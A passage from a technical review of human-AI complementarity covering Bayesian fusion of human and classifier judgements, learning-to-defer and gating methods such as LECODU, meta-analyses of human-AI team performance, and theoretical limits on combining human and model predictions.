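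People can overcount in the same way when they combine the judgements themselves. Agarwal, Moehring and Rajpurkar found that radiologists who saw an AI's predictions didn't account for the correlation between those predictions and their own information. The radiologists also gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own.

### How correlation limits the gain

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, estimate the dependence between human and model judgements instead of assuming there is none. They added four levels of noise to 1,200 ImageNet photographs to make 4,800 images. The 145 participants made 28,997 classifications and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. The researchers also ran five image classifiers, each with four amounts of extra training on noisy images.

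A classifier gives a probability for each of the 16 classes, while a person gives one label and one confidence rating. The Bayesian model handles this difference by assuming that both have an underlying score for every class. The scores vary randomly from image to image but are higher on average for the true class. For each class, the person's and classifier's scores come from a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The classifier's probabilities reveal its scores, but the person's scores are hidden. The person usually picks the class with the highest hidden score, and the size of that score determines whether the rating is low, medium or high. The method estimates the correlation and the other quantities from images with known classes, then calculates how likely each class is for a new image.

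The researchers asked when a person and a classifier together outperform both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers. This test is stricter than the usual one for complementarity, which compares the pair with each member working alone. An ideal combiner can hardly fail the usual test, because it can always ignore the weaker member. The stricter test is relevant when choosing between adding an AI and adding a second person.

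Let $d_H$ and $d_M$ be the average lead of the true class in the person's and the classifier's scores, divided by the size of the random variation. The accuracy of each pair rises with a quantity *r*:

$$r_{HM}^2=\frac{d_H^2+d_M^2-2\rho_{HM}d_Hd_M}{1-\rho_{HM}^2},\qquad r_{HH}^2=\frac{2d_H^2}{1+\rho_{HH}},\qquad r_{MM}^2=\frac{2d_M^2}{1+\rho_{MM}}$$

The mixed pair performs best when $r_{HM}$ is the largest. If the person and the classifier are equally good, this happens as long as they are less correlated with each other than two people are and than two classifiers are. If one is much better, two of the better kind outperform the mixed pair.

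The size of the permitted gap depends on the correlations. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the condition with correlations close to those in their data: 0.33 between a person and a classifier, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two classifiers. With these values, a classifier helps a person more than a second person would if $d_M$ is at least 79% of $d_H$. A person helps a classifier more than a second classifier would if $d_H$ is at least 72% of $d_M$. Even if the errors of people and classifiers were uncorrelated, the thresholds would fall only to 48% and 41%.

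At the lowest noise level, the estimated correlations were about 0.4 for a person and a classifier, 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Mixed pairs were generally the most accurate, but a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker classifier, did not always beat two people.

In the same experiment, combining the labels alone gave 89.5% accuracy at the lowest noise level and 63.6% at the highest. Adding the classifier's probabilities, the person's confidence ratings and a correction for typical mistakes on each class raised accuracy to 93.3% and 74.8%. The classifier's probabilities contributed most to this gain. The confidence ratings helped about as much as the correction for typical mistakes, and they are easier to collect because people only have to choose between three options.

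These thresholds depend on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, object to such assumptions and derive a condition for yes-or-no questions without them. It applies when any answer that the person and the AI agree on becomes the final answer. The combined system then beats each of them alone exactly when the person is right in most of the conflicts settled in the person's favour and the AI is right in most of those settled in the AI's favour. They applied the condition to seven clinical studies of assisted decisions. In one, on knee scans, radiologists kept their own answer against the AI's in 440 readings and were right in only 202. Their final accuracy was 77%, compared with 80% for the AI alone. Researchers can use the condition to diagnose such a failure afterwards, but unlike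 the formula of Steyvers and colleagues, it can't predict from separate tests of people and models whether a pair will work.

### Training the model for the team

Kerrigan, Steyvers and their colleagues combined human answers with those of classifiers that others had designed to work alone. Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar (2020), in *Learning to Complement Humans*, had already trained a classifier to improve the whole team's result. For each case, their system decides whether to request a person's answer at a cost *c*. Its score is the accuracy of the final answers minus the total cost of these requests.

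One version learns a single number *q* for each case, which is close to 1 when the system should query a person. During training, the system averages the person's answer and the classifier's probabilities, with weights *q* and 1 − *q*. The loss is the error of this average plus *cq*. Where *q* is close to 1, the classifier's errors hardly affect the loss, so training improves the classifier mainly on the cases it will handle alone. When this version queries a person, it outputs the person's answer, which makes it a form of deferral. This worked better in tests than merging the person's answer with the classifier's output.

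The other version uses fusion. It contains three networks, which predict the true class from the case, the person's answer from the case, and the true class from both the case and the person's answer. Together they let the system calculate the value of asking a person before it asks. In the earlier example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the system alone has a 0.6 chance of being right. If it asks the person who is right 80% of the time, the fused label will follow that person's answer, so the chance rises to 0.8. Asking is worthwhile if *c* is below 0.2. If the model starts at 0.9 and 0.1, neither possible answer would change the fused label, so the value of asking is zero even though the model may be wrong.

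Wilder and colleagues compared joint training of all the parts with training the classifier first. On galaxy photographs that volunteers had sorted into five classes, joint training of the fusion version lowered the combined penalty for errors and human queries by an average of 39% for the simplest networks and 9% for larger ones. On slides of lymph nodes that might contain breast cancer, the average gain ranged from 4.5% for the simplest network to almost nothing for the largest. This agrees with the later proof by Charusaie and colleagues that training in stages does less harm when the classifier is flexible. When a missed cancer counted twice as much as a false alarm, joint training improved the largest network's result by 1.7%.

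Joint training also changed which slides the classifier got right. Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a group containing only 10% of the slides. The separately trained classifier was wrong on 29% of this group. The jointly trained classifier made no errors on it, but made more than the separately trained one on slides that the pathologists almost always got right. There were only 127 slides with pathologists' answers, so the group held about a dozen, and some of the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

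Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues extended complementary training from predicting labels to choosing actions, where past records show results only for the actions people took. In *Human-AI Collaboration with Bandit Feedback* (2021), joint training significantly outperformed both the person alone and the algorithm alone, but training in stages did not always. When human decisions cost too much, the system learned to leave every decision to the algorithm. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (2023) extends the approach to past records in which people always took the same action in similar cases, and to future cases that differ from past ones.

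### A classifier in a team of experts

Hemmer, Schellhammer and colleagues (2022), in *Forming Effective Human-AI Teams*, train a classifier alongside several human experts with different strengths. They adapt the 1991 mixture-of-experts model, using a gate to give each expert and the classifier a weight. During training, the system adds the weights of the experts who gave the true class to the classifier's weight times its probability for that class. The loss is the negative logarithm of this total. It falls when the gate shifts weight to an expert who is right, and when the classifier improves on cases where it has a large weight. After training, the expert or classifier with the largest weight answers alone.

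The method looked very strong in tests with simulated experts. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs whose 100 narrow classes form 20 broad ones, each simulated expert classified about 70 of the narrow classes perfectly and guessed on the rest. Teams with two to ten such experts beat their best member by an average of 19.7%. Most of this gain came from choosing between experts, since adding the classifier to an experts-only team gained only about 1%.

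The gains were much smaller with real radiologists. The experiment tested four teams, each with two radiologists and the classifier, on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. The teams beat their better radiologist by 0.11, 0.71, 1.52 and 0.20 percentage points. The classifier alone scored only 83 to 85%, but in the team examined most closely it was right on 97.7% of the X-rays the gate gave it, against 78.9% and 96.4% for the two radiologists on the same X-rays. The gate had found cases that suited the classifier, but one radiologist was nearly as good on them. The simulated experts' strengths followed the image classes, which a gate can learn to recognise, whereas real radiologists' strengths may be less closely tied to anything visible in the image.

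### The cost of human answers and of learning how people err

Both the confusion-matrix rule and the Bayesian model need a person's answer on every case, so their coverage is zero. Hemmer and colleagues let the classifier handle some cases alone, but they set no penalty for using human work and no limit on how many cases one expert receives. Zhang and colleagues criticised the missing penalty, among other things, when they designed their tissue system in 2024. Wilder and colleagues do penalise each human answer, but their fusion version can only choose between the AI alone and the AI with a person, and their other version only between the AI and the person. None of these systems could choose among all three modes.

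These systems also need records of the mistakes people make. Hemmer and colleagues' method requires every expert's answer on every training case, and they could not add a third radiologist to any team because too few X-rays had answers from the same three people. Steyvers and colleagues used one set of parameters for all 145 participants because they had few answers from each. A system trained this way models the average person's errors, which may differ from those of a pathologist who tends to mistake adenoma for cancer. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) addresses the related problem of choosing which experts' answers to combine on each case, after a model has narrowed the labels they may pick from.

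A hospital that installs such a system has to collect these records again for its own staff. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of a pneumonia detector in a new hospital, which can't determine when to defer until it has learned the strengths and weaknesses of the radiologists there. They propose an active learning method, in which the system picks the cases that will reveal most about where a radiologist errs, and the radiologist answers only those.

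## Measuring whether people and models complement each other, 2021 to 2025

A system that combines a person and a model achieves complementarity, which many papers call "synergy", when it does better than either one alone. A lower standard is to do better than the person alone, which *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls "human augmentation".

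In the example with 100 tissue patches, the pathologist with AI advice scored about 78.5. That meets the low standard but not the high one, because the AI alone scored 80. The gate that scored 85 meets both. Vaccaro and colleagues accept the low standard where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

The high standard has a small statistical bias against the combined system. If the person and the AI are equally good, chance will usually make one of them score higher in a small sample, and the combined system has to beat that higher score. Neither standard accounts for the person's time, so later studies plot accuracy against coverage.

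### How much of the possible gain a team achieves

Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, measure how much a team could have gained, which a pass or fail result doesn't show. They call this the complementarity potential and define it as the average loss of the better party, because a perfect team would remove all of that loss. In the tissue example, the AI is the better party and gets 20 patches wrong, so the potential is 20.

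They split the potential into two parts. The inherent part is what the weaker party could contribute by answering alone, which here is the 13 patches that only the pathologist gets right. The collaborative part is the 7 patches that both get wrong, where the team would have to find an answer that neither gave. For losses that are not just right or wrong, let $a_i$ and $h_i$ be the losses of the AI and the person on case *i*. If the AI is better overall, then over *N* cases

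$$\text{potential}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\max(0,\,a_i-h_i)}_{\text{inherent}}+\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_i\min(a_i,\,h_i)}_{\text{collaborative}}$$

On every case the two terms add up to $a_i$, so the total is the AI's average loss.

The complementarity effect is the part of the potential that the team achieves. The gate in the example sent 20 patches to the pathologist and gained 5 correct labels. If only the pathologist was right on 9 of those patches and only the AI was right on 4, the inherent effect is 9 and the collaborative effect is −4, because the system lost the AI's 4 correct labels. The total is then 5, a quarter of the potential. If a combiner also correctly labels one patch that both got wrong, the collaborative effect rises to −3 and the total to 6.

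The name "collaborative" is a little misleading, because this part also includes all the harm done by overruling a correct answer. This part can never be positive for a gate that only chooses between two answers. The potential also assumes that a team could make no errors, but some images may not contain enough information to settle the diagnosis, and then even an ideal team would score below 100%. The gate's gain of 5 patches is 38% of the 13 that a perfect selector could gain.

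Hemmer and colleagues name two sources of complementarity. One is information asymmetry, in which one party has information that the other lacks. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while a driving assistant may have laser measurements that the driver can't see. The other is capability asymmetry, in which the parties have the same information but process it differently.

Two experiments each tested one source of complementarity. In both, people answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. In the first, 101 people estimated the prices of 15 houses. The AI used the address, the floor area and the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. About half the participants also saw a photograph of each house, which the AI did not have. In the second, 144 people sorted 15 noisy photographs from the collection of Steyvers and colleagues into 16 classes. Some worked with an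 ordinary classifier, and the others with one that had also learned from people's answers so that it would do better on images people find hard. The table gives average errors in dollars for the houses and error rates for the images.

| Condition | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Inherent potential | Share of it achieved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Houses, no photograph | $251,282 | $163,080 | $160,095 | $42,995 | 34% |
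| Houses, with photograph | $200,510 | $163,080 | $148,009 | $61,970 | 45% |
| Images, ordinary classifier | 30.0% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 6.4 points | 58% |
| Images, complementary classifier | 29.5% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 24.8 points | 89% |

All four teams did better than the AI, though the gain for houses without photographs was not statistically significant. The photographs lowered people's own error by about $51,000 but the team's by only $12,000, so the team's final estimates left out much of what people learned from them.

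Working with the complementary classifier instead of the ordinary one nearly halved people's error. However, the researchers had picked the 15 images so that each classifier got exactly four wrong. On the full set of test images, the complementary classifier was wrong 33.8% of the time and the ordinary one 26.7%. The experiment shows how much a different pattern of mistakes helps when accuracy is equal, but not whether it helps enough to make up for a seven-point drop in the AI's own accuracy.

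### Do explanations help people beat the AI?

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, listed eight earlier studies in which explanations of the AI's answers had improved people's decisions, but the team did not beat the AI alone in any of them. Many researchers had hoped that explanations would let people notice when the AI was wrong. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI 87% and the team 75%. The AI was so far ahead that there may have been few mistakes a person could catch.

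Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 crowdworkers for three tasks. In the first two, participants decided whether each of 50 reviews was positive, with beer reviews in one task and book reviews in the other. The AI got 84% right in both. In the third, participants answered 20 logic questions from the US law school admission test, of which the AI got 65% right. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right, and they earned a bonus for scores they could not reach by copying the AI.

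For each task, one group worked alone and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw explanations, which highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave a short argument for an answer to a logic question. Some explanations supported only the AI's first choice, others also covered its second, and an "adaptive" version added the second only when the AI's confidence was low. For the reviews, some groups got explanations that a researcher had written by hand, to test whether better explanations would help.

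Every team of a person and an AI scored higher than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. When people also saw an explanation of the AI's first choice, they scored 88%. No kind of explanation improved scores significantly on any task compared with showing the AI's confidence.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's first choice raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, the same explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were obvious to most people. The adaptive version made people agree less often with an unsure AI, but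 they still had to find the right answer themselves. Even so, on the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw human-written adaptive explanations called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

The result shows that assisted decisions can be better than those made by the person or the model alone when the two are well matched. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had removed ambiguous reviews and participants learned at once whether each decision was right, which few workers do outside an experiment.

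### What a hundred experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To combine accuracy, error and quality scores, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

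The combined systems did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64, but worse than the better party, with a *g* of −0.23 and a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. The average conceals large differences:

| Comparisons with the better party | Average *g* |
|---|---:|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from fixed options) | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks (open-ended answers) | +0.19 |
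| Person better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than the person | −0.54 |

The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but it differs significantly from the loss on decision tasks. Showing explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference.

The result depended most on whether people or the AI performed better alone. One study used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on each. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, better than either alone. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team scored 69%, which was below the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Whether or not that is true, people who follow only some of a stronger AI's advice will usually score below it.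 But that can't explain why the bird teams beat both people and the AI alone, which required people to pick the right cases on which to follow the AI.

The same pattern appears among individuals. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, asked volunteers of very different skill to decide whether blood vessels in videos of mouse brains were flowing or blocked. Novices improved with the AI's advice but did not reach its accuracy. Highly skilled people could generally tell when to follow it and kept or improved their scores. Results varied most among people about as accurate as the AI. Because the volunteers were good at recognising flowing vessels, an AI that raised more false alarms but missed fewer blockages helped them more than other versions with the same overall accuracy. In their seven clinical studies, Campagner and colleagues report a related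 problem they call the "dominance trap", in which people may stop correcting the AI's mistakes when it is much stronger than they are.

This evidence mostly concerns assisted decisions, since in over 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The average loss is therefore of little use for judging gates or fusion. Agarwal and colleagues and Steyvers and colleagues reported more favourable results for those methods. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis gave people and the AI separate subtasks in advance. Their average *g* was +0.22, but it was based on only four comparisons, so the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

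The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents searched for studies and extracted the results of 420 papers. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). This loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference may not be real. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes came with a score for the AI alone, so most of this literature can't show whether a team is complementary. Systems that divided the work between people and AI compared more favorably with the better of the two alone, but those experiments may have differed in other ways too. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

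In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) use the term "synergy gap" for the difference between what such systems achieve and what they could. They argue that better explanations and interfaces can close only part of this gap. Drawing on workshops and published research, they list six things that designers need to consider together: the social and technical context, assumptions about how decisions are made, the people involved, the AI's capabilities, the interaction, and the evaluation. They include people's skills and accountability in evaluation, as well as accuracy. The list is a guide to design choices, and they do not test which choices narrow the gap.

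### When a mixture can beat both parties

Theory can rule out some designs before anyone runs an experiment. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds, such as early and late stages of a disease. On cases of kind *i*, the AI has an average loss of $a_i$ and the unaided person $h_i$. The theory makes two assumptions. The combined system's loss on each kind depends only on these two numbers, and it lies between them. The system then behaves like a mixture that gives the person some weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1:

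$$c_i=(1-w_i)\,a_i+w_i\,h_i$$

Suppose that the AI's overall average loss *A* is no higher than the person's, *H*. Using the person changes the loss on each kind by $w_i(h_i-a_i)$, so the system beats the AI only if the average of $w_i(a_i-h_i)$ is positive. Splitting this average into a product of averages and a covariance gives the condition

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,\;a-h)\;>\;(H-A)\,\mathbb{E}[w]$$

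The covariance is large when the person gets more weight on the kinds of cases where the AI does worst relative to the person. It has to outweigh the performance lost by relying on a party who is worse on average. A gate that chooses between AI and person is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1.

A design fails if the weight is the same for every kind of case or if both parties perform equally well on all kinds, because the covariance is then zero. It also fails if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind, because no mixture can then beat that party.

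Donahue and colleagues illustrate the condition with doctors who grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. There are two equally common kinds of patients, and losses are measured in grades.

| | Weight on doctor | Doctor | AI | Combined |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| *Less variation:* kind 1 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| kind 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *More variation:* kind 1 | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
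| kind 2 | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Average | | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor's and the AI's averages and the weights are the same in both halves. Only the second system beats the AI, because its doctor and AI differ more from one kind of patient to the other. The right-hand side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in both halves. The covariance is 0.100 in the first half and 0.175 in the second, so only the second exceeds 0.125.

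The doctor and the AI can complement each other even if they find the same patients hard. If the doctor's losses on two kinds of patient are 1.48 and 0.02 and the AI's are 0.53 and 0.47, both do worse on the first kind, yet the combined loss is again 0.45. The benefit of combining them depends on how the difference between their losses varies across patients.

Under these assumptions, complementarity limits fairness because it can't improve on the doctor's decisions for every kind of patient. If it did, the AI would have to be better than the doctor on every kind, and then no mixture could beat the AI. At least one group therefore does no better than with the doctor alone, or does worse. In the second half of the table, the loss for patients of kind 2 rises from 0.35 with the doctor to 0.46 with the combined system. A perfect selector would keep it at 0.35.

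The second assumption fits gates and many assisted decisions, but fusion can violate it, as the ideal combiner did in the earlier chest X-ray example. The impossibility results don't apply to such a combiner.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions for complementarity based on how the errors of people and models correlate, and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of forecasting benchmarks. Prompting models to err in a different direction from people had little effect.

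### Why no fixed rule is safe

Donahue and colleagues take the weights as given. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, ask whether someone could choose a good rule without data on how the parties perform together. They consider yes-or-no questions on which each party gives a calibrated probability, and a deterministic rule turns these probabilities alone into an answer. They call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the worst party in every possible setting, which is a much lower bar than complementarity.

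They prove that every reliable rule follows the same party on every case, except possibly when another party is completely certain. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and trusting the most confident party are all unreliable. An invented example with 31 patients shows how averaging fails.

| Patients | Truth | Doctor's probability of illness | AI's probability of illness | Average |
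|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | Ill | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.425 |
| 1 | Healthy | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 27 | Healthy | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. The doctor gives four patients a probability of 0.75, and three of them are ill. The AI gives 30 patients a probability of 0.10, and three of them are ill. The doctor makes one mistake and the AI makes three. Averaging their probabilities also makes three, because it classifies the ill patients as healthy. For 31 more patients, the doctor and the AI swap roles. Over all 62 patients, each party makes four mistakes, while averaging makes six, as does trusting the more confident party. Peng and colleagues prove the theorem by building a similar counterexample for any rule that doesn't always follow one party.

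A calibrated probability need not stay calibrated once the other party's estimate is known. The AI's estimate of 0.10 is correct on average over 30 patients, but the three to whom the doctor gives 0.75 are all ill. Even a party that gives a probability of 0.95 may be wrong in exactly the cases where the other disagrees. Complete certainty avoids this problem, because a calibrated party is always right when it is certain. The one safe arrangement is therefore for one party to make the decisions and the other to overrule only mistakes it is certain about.

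The theorem still allows gains from learning. Suppose the hospital has past records with both probabilities and the true diagnosis for each patient. In these records, patients with the pair 0.75 and 0.10, in either order, were always ill, and patients given 0 by either party were always healthy. A combiner that has learned these patterns gets all 62 patients right, on the same data where averaging failed. The theorem is about rules that must work in every possible setting, while a trained combiner only has to work in the setting its records describe. Deferral methods use joint records too, and their gates can also use information about the case itself, which the rules in the theorem can't. However, if the staff or the patients change, the old records may no longer describe the setting, and good performance is no longer guaranteed.

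Independent judgments are another way to avoid the theorem's limit. A majority of jurors is more accurate than a single juror if they vote independently and each has a better than even chance of being right. Peng and colleagues point out that nobody can generally ensure such independence between a person and an algorithm. The theorem also depends on measuring performance by the number of errors. If performance is instead measured by the squared error of the predicted probabilities, a simple average of the predictions is never worse than the worst party. It is not known whether the theorem extends to more than two classes.

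### What one party knows that the other lacks

These gains require each party to have information the other lacks, and joint records can show whether they do. Peng and colleagues describe a method by Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) that finds groups of cases one party can't tell apart. If the other party's answers still predict the outcome within such a group, they contain information the first party lacks.

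Suppose a model receives identical data for 100 patients, 30 of whom are ill, so it gives them all the same probability of illness. A doctor flags 40 of them, and 24 of those are ill. If the flags were unrelated to the illness, only about 12 would be, so the doctor must be using information that the model lacks, such as how the patients look. The model alone would call everyone healthy and make 30 mistakes. Following the doctor gives 16 false alarms and 6 missed patients, or 22 mistakes, which is 8 fewer than the model alone. If only 18 of the 40 flagged patients had been ill, the flags would still have predicted illness, but calling everyone healthy would have remained the best choice, so the doctor's information would not have improved this decision.

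Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn this into a general definition. The value *v* of some information is the amount by which it can reduce the expected loss, compared with the best decision made without it. If *H* is the person's information and *A* the AI's, the extra value of the AI's information is

$$v(A\mid H)=v(A,H)-v(H)$$

Swapping *A* and *H* gives the person's extra value. If the AI has only information that the person already has, its extra value is zero, however accurate it is alone.

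The AI's extra value can also be larger than its value alone. Suppose 20 patients are ill and 1,000 are healthy. The doctor and the AI each flag all 20 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, and their false alarms are independent, so they both flag about 10 of the same healthy patients. With only one party's flags, a flagged patient has a 17% chance of being ill, so the most accurate decision is to call everyone healthy. This gives 20 mistakes, the same as with no flags at all. With both sets of flags, about 30 patients have two flags and 20 of them are ill, so calling those 30 ill gives only about 10 mistakes. The AI's extra value is therefore about 10 correct diagnoses, but a test of the AI alone would put its value at zero.

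The same approach can cover information that neither party uses. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes a framework for valuing every available signal in a task, as well as the decisions of the person and the AI. For instance, if a patient's age still improves predictions once the doctor's decision is included, the doctor is not making full use of it, and a designer could draw the doctor's attention to it.

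These values assume that someone uses the information as well as possible. When a person combines the AI's output with their own judgement, Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for imperfect use from the extra value. If this penalty exceeds the extra value, the AI's help makes the person's decisions worse.

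## The first three-way gates, 2024

Two papers from 2024 use a single gate to choose among all three modes. Zhang and colleagues' tissue system, described earlier, does this for groups of people. It is called LECODU, short for "Learning to Complement and to Defer to Multiple Users". *Defer-and-Fusion* (Charusaie, Fesharaki and Samadi, 2024) does it for one person. Unlike in two-way systems, it is unclear why these gates should ever leave a case to the person alone if a combiner can use the person's answer together with the AI's.

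### How LECODU is built

LECODU learns from images whose correct labels are unknown. Each training image has labels from three people, who may disagree. Zhang and colleagues first train an image classifier on one label per image, using methods that tolerate wrong labels. They then keep the classifier fixed while they train the gate and the combiner. Training in stages may reduce performance only slightly with networks this large.

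The gate and the combiner still need target labels for training. A method called CROWDLAB estimates a consensus label from the three human labels and the classifier's probabilities, and scores its reliability between 0 and 1. LECODU trains only on images that score above 0.5. When simulated annotators were wrong half the time, a majority vote of three gave the right label for 69% of the training photographs, and CROWDLAB did for 98%.

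Most of that improvement must come from the classifier, which makes the training somewhat circular. Where the classifier is confidently wrong, the consensus label may repeat the mistake, and the gate then learns that the AI can handle such images. The consensus labels' error rate of 2% is about half the classifier's own error rate of about 4% on the test photographs, so the labels could hide a good part of the errors that the gate should learn to detect.

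For up to *M* people, the gate has 2*M* + 1 outputs. With three people, its seven options are the AI alone, the AI with one, two or three people, and one, two or three people without the AI. The gate decides only how many people to ask, and the system picks them at random. Choosing among all combinations of named people and the AI would take 15 outputs for three people and 2,047 for ten, instead of 7 and 21. Picking at random treats everyone as equally accurate, although Zhang and colleagues later reported that the three pathologists were 91%, 88% and 99% accurate.

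The combiner's input has one slot for the AI and one for each person, and each slot holds one number per class. A person's label becomes a 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. LECODU fills every slot that the chosen option doesn't use with zeros. For the tissue patch from the earlier example, with the classes in the order normal, serrated, adenoma and adenocarcinoma, four of the seven inputs could look like this:

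| Option | AI | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.08, 0.46, 0.44, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| AI with one person | 0.08, 0.46, 0.44, 0.02 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One person | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Two people | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The combiner turns these 16 numbers into a probability for each class. It never receives the image.

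Let $q_{\hat y}$ be the combiner's probability for the consensus label, $g_j$ the gate's probability for option *j*, and $k_j$ the number of people that option uses. The loss on one image is

$$L=-\log q_{\hat y}+\lambda\sum_j g_j k_j$$

The sum is the expected number of people consulted, so each person counts as one in both joint mode and deferral. On one test photograph, the gate assigned a probability of 0.93 to the AI alone and 0.01 or 0.02 to each of the other options, which gives an expected 0.15 people. Raising λ reduces the number of people consulted, and in the tests it also reduced accuracy.

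### Training a gate that must pick one option

When the system is in use, the gate takes the option with its largest output. Like the error count, this hard choice can't guide training, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. LECODU avoids the problem with the Gumbel-softmax, which adds a random number $n_j$ to the logarithm of each option's probability $p_j$ and replaces the hard choice with weights:

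$$z_j=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_j+n_j)/\tau\big)}{\sum_k\exp\big((\log p_k+n_k)/\tau\big)},\qquad n_j=-\log(-\log u_j)$$

Each $u_j$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. These random numbers give option *j* the largest weight with probability exactly $p_j$, so training sometimes tries options to which the gate currently gives a low probability. The temperature τ controls how close the weights are to a hard choice. Suppose a gate gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.2 and −0.3.

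| Option | Probability | Weight at τ = 0.1 | Weight at τ = 1 | Weight at τ = 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI alone | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| AI and person | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Person alone | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

This draw selects joint mode. At the lowest temperature, the weights are close to the hard choice, but the other two options hardly affect the loss. At a temperature of 5, which Zhang and colleagues use for their gate, all three options affect the loss, so the gate learns about each of them from every image.

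### Accuracy against the number of human labels

Zhang and colleagues tested LECODU on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and on the tissue patches. One set of human labels for the photographs, CIFAR-10H, has about 51 real labels per image, from which the system draws up to three. The other sets come from simulated annotators who mislabel 20 to 50% of the images. The table's three middle columns show accuracy in per cent with 2,000 human labels per 10,000 images. LECOMH, an earlier system from the same group, can use the AI alone or with people but can't defer to people alone.

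| Test | One person | AI alone | Best deferral method | LECOMH | LECODU | LECODU, 10,000 labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10H | 95.17 | 97.41 | 98.24 | 98.78 | 98.83 | 98.99 |
| 20% noise | 79.85 | 96.64 | 97.53 | 98.25 | 98.87 | 98.94 |
| 30% noise | 70.34 | 96.52 | 96.97 | 96.96 | 97.42 | 98.20 |
| 40% noise | 60.67 | 96.33 | 94.90 | 96.34 | 96.80 | 97.31 |
| 50% noise | 50.03 | 95.90 | 92.68 | 95.77 | 95.95 | 96.12 |
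| Tissue | 92.89 | 82.44 | 87.79 | 95.82 | 98.13 | 99.86 |

On CIFAR-10H, asking for 2,000 human labels, one for every five photographs, produced 142 more correct classifications than the AI alone, or one for every 14 labels. Asking for more than 4,000 labels brought no further gain. With 50% noise, the benefit nearly vanished. 2,000 labels produced 5 more correct classifications, which could easily be chance, and 10,000 labels produced 22 more, or one for about every 450 labels.

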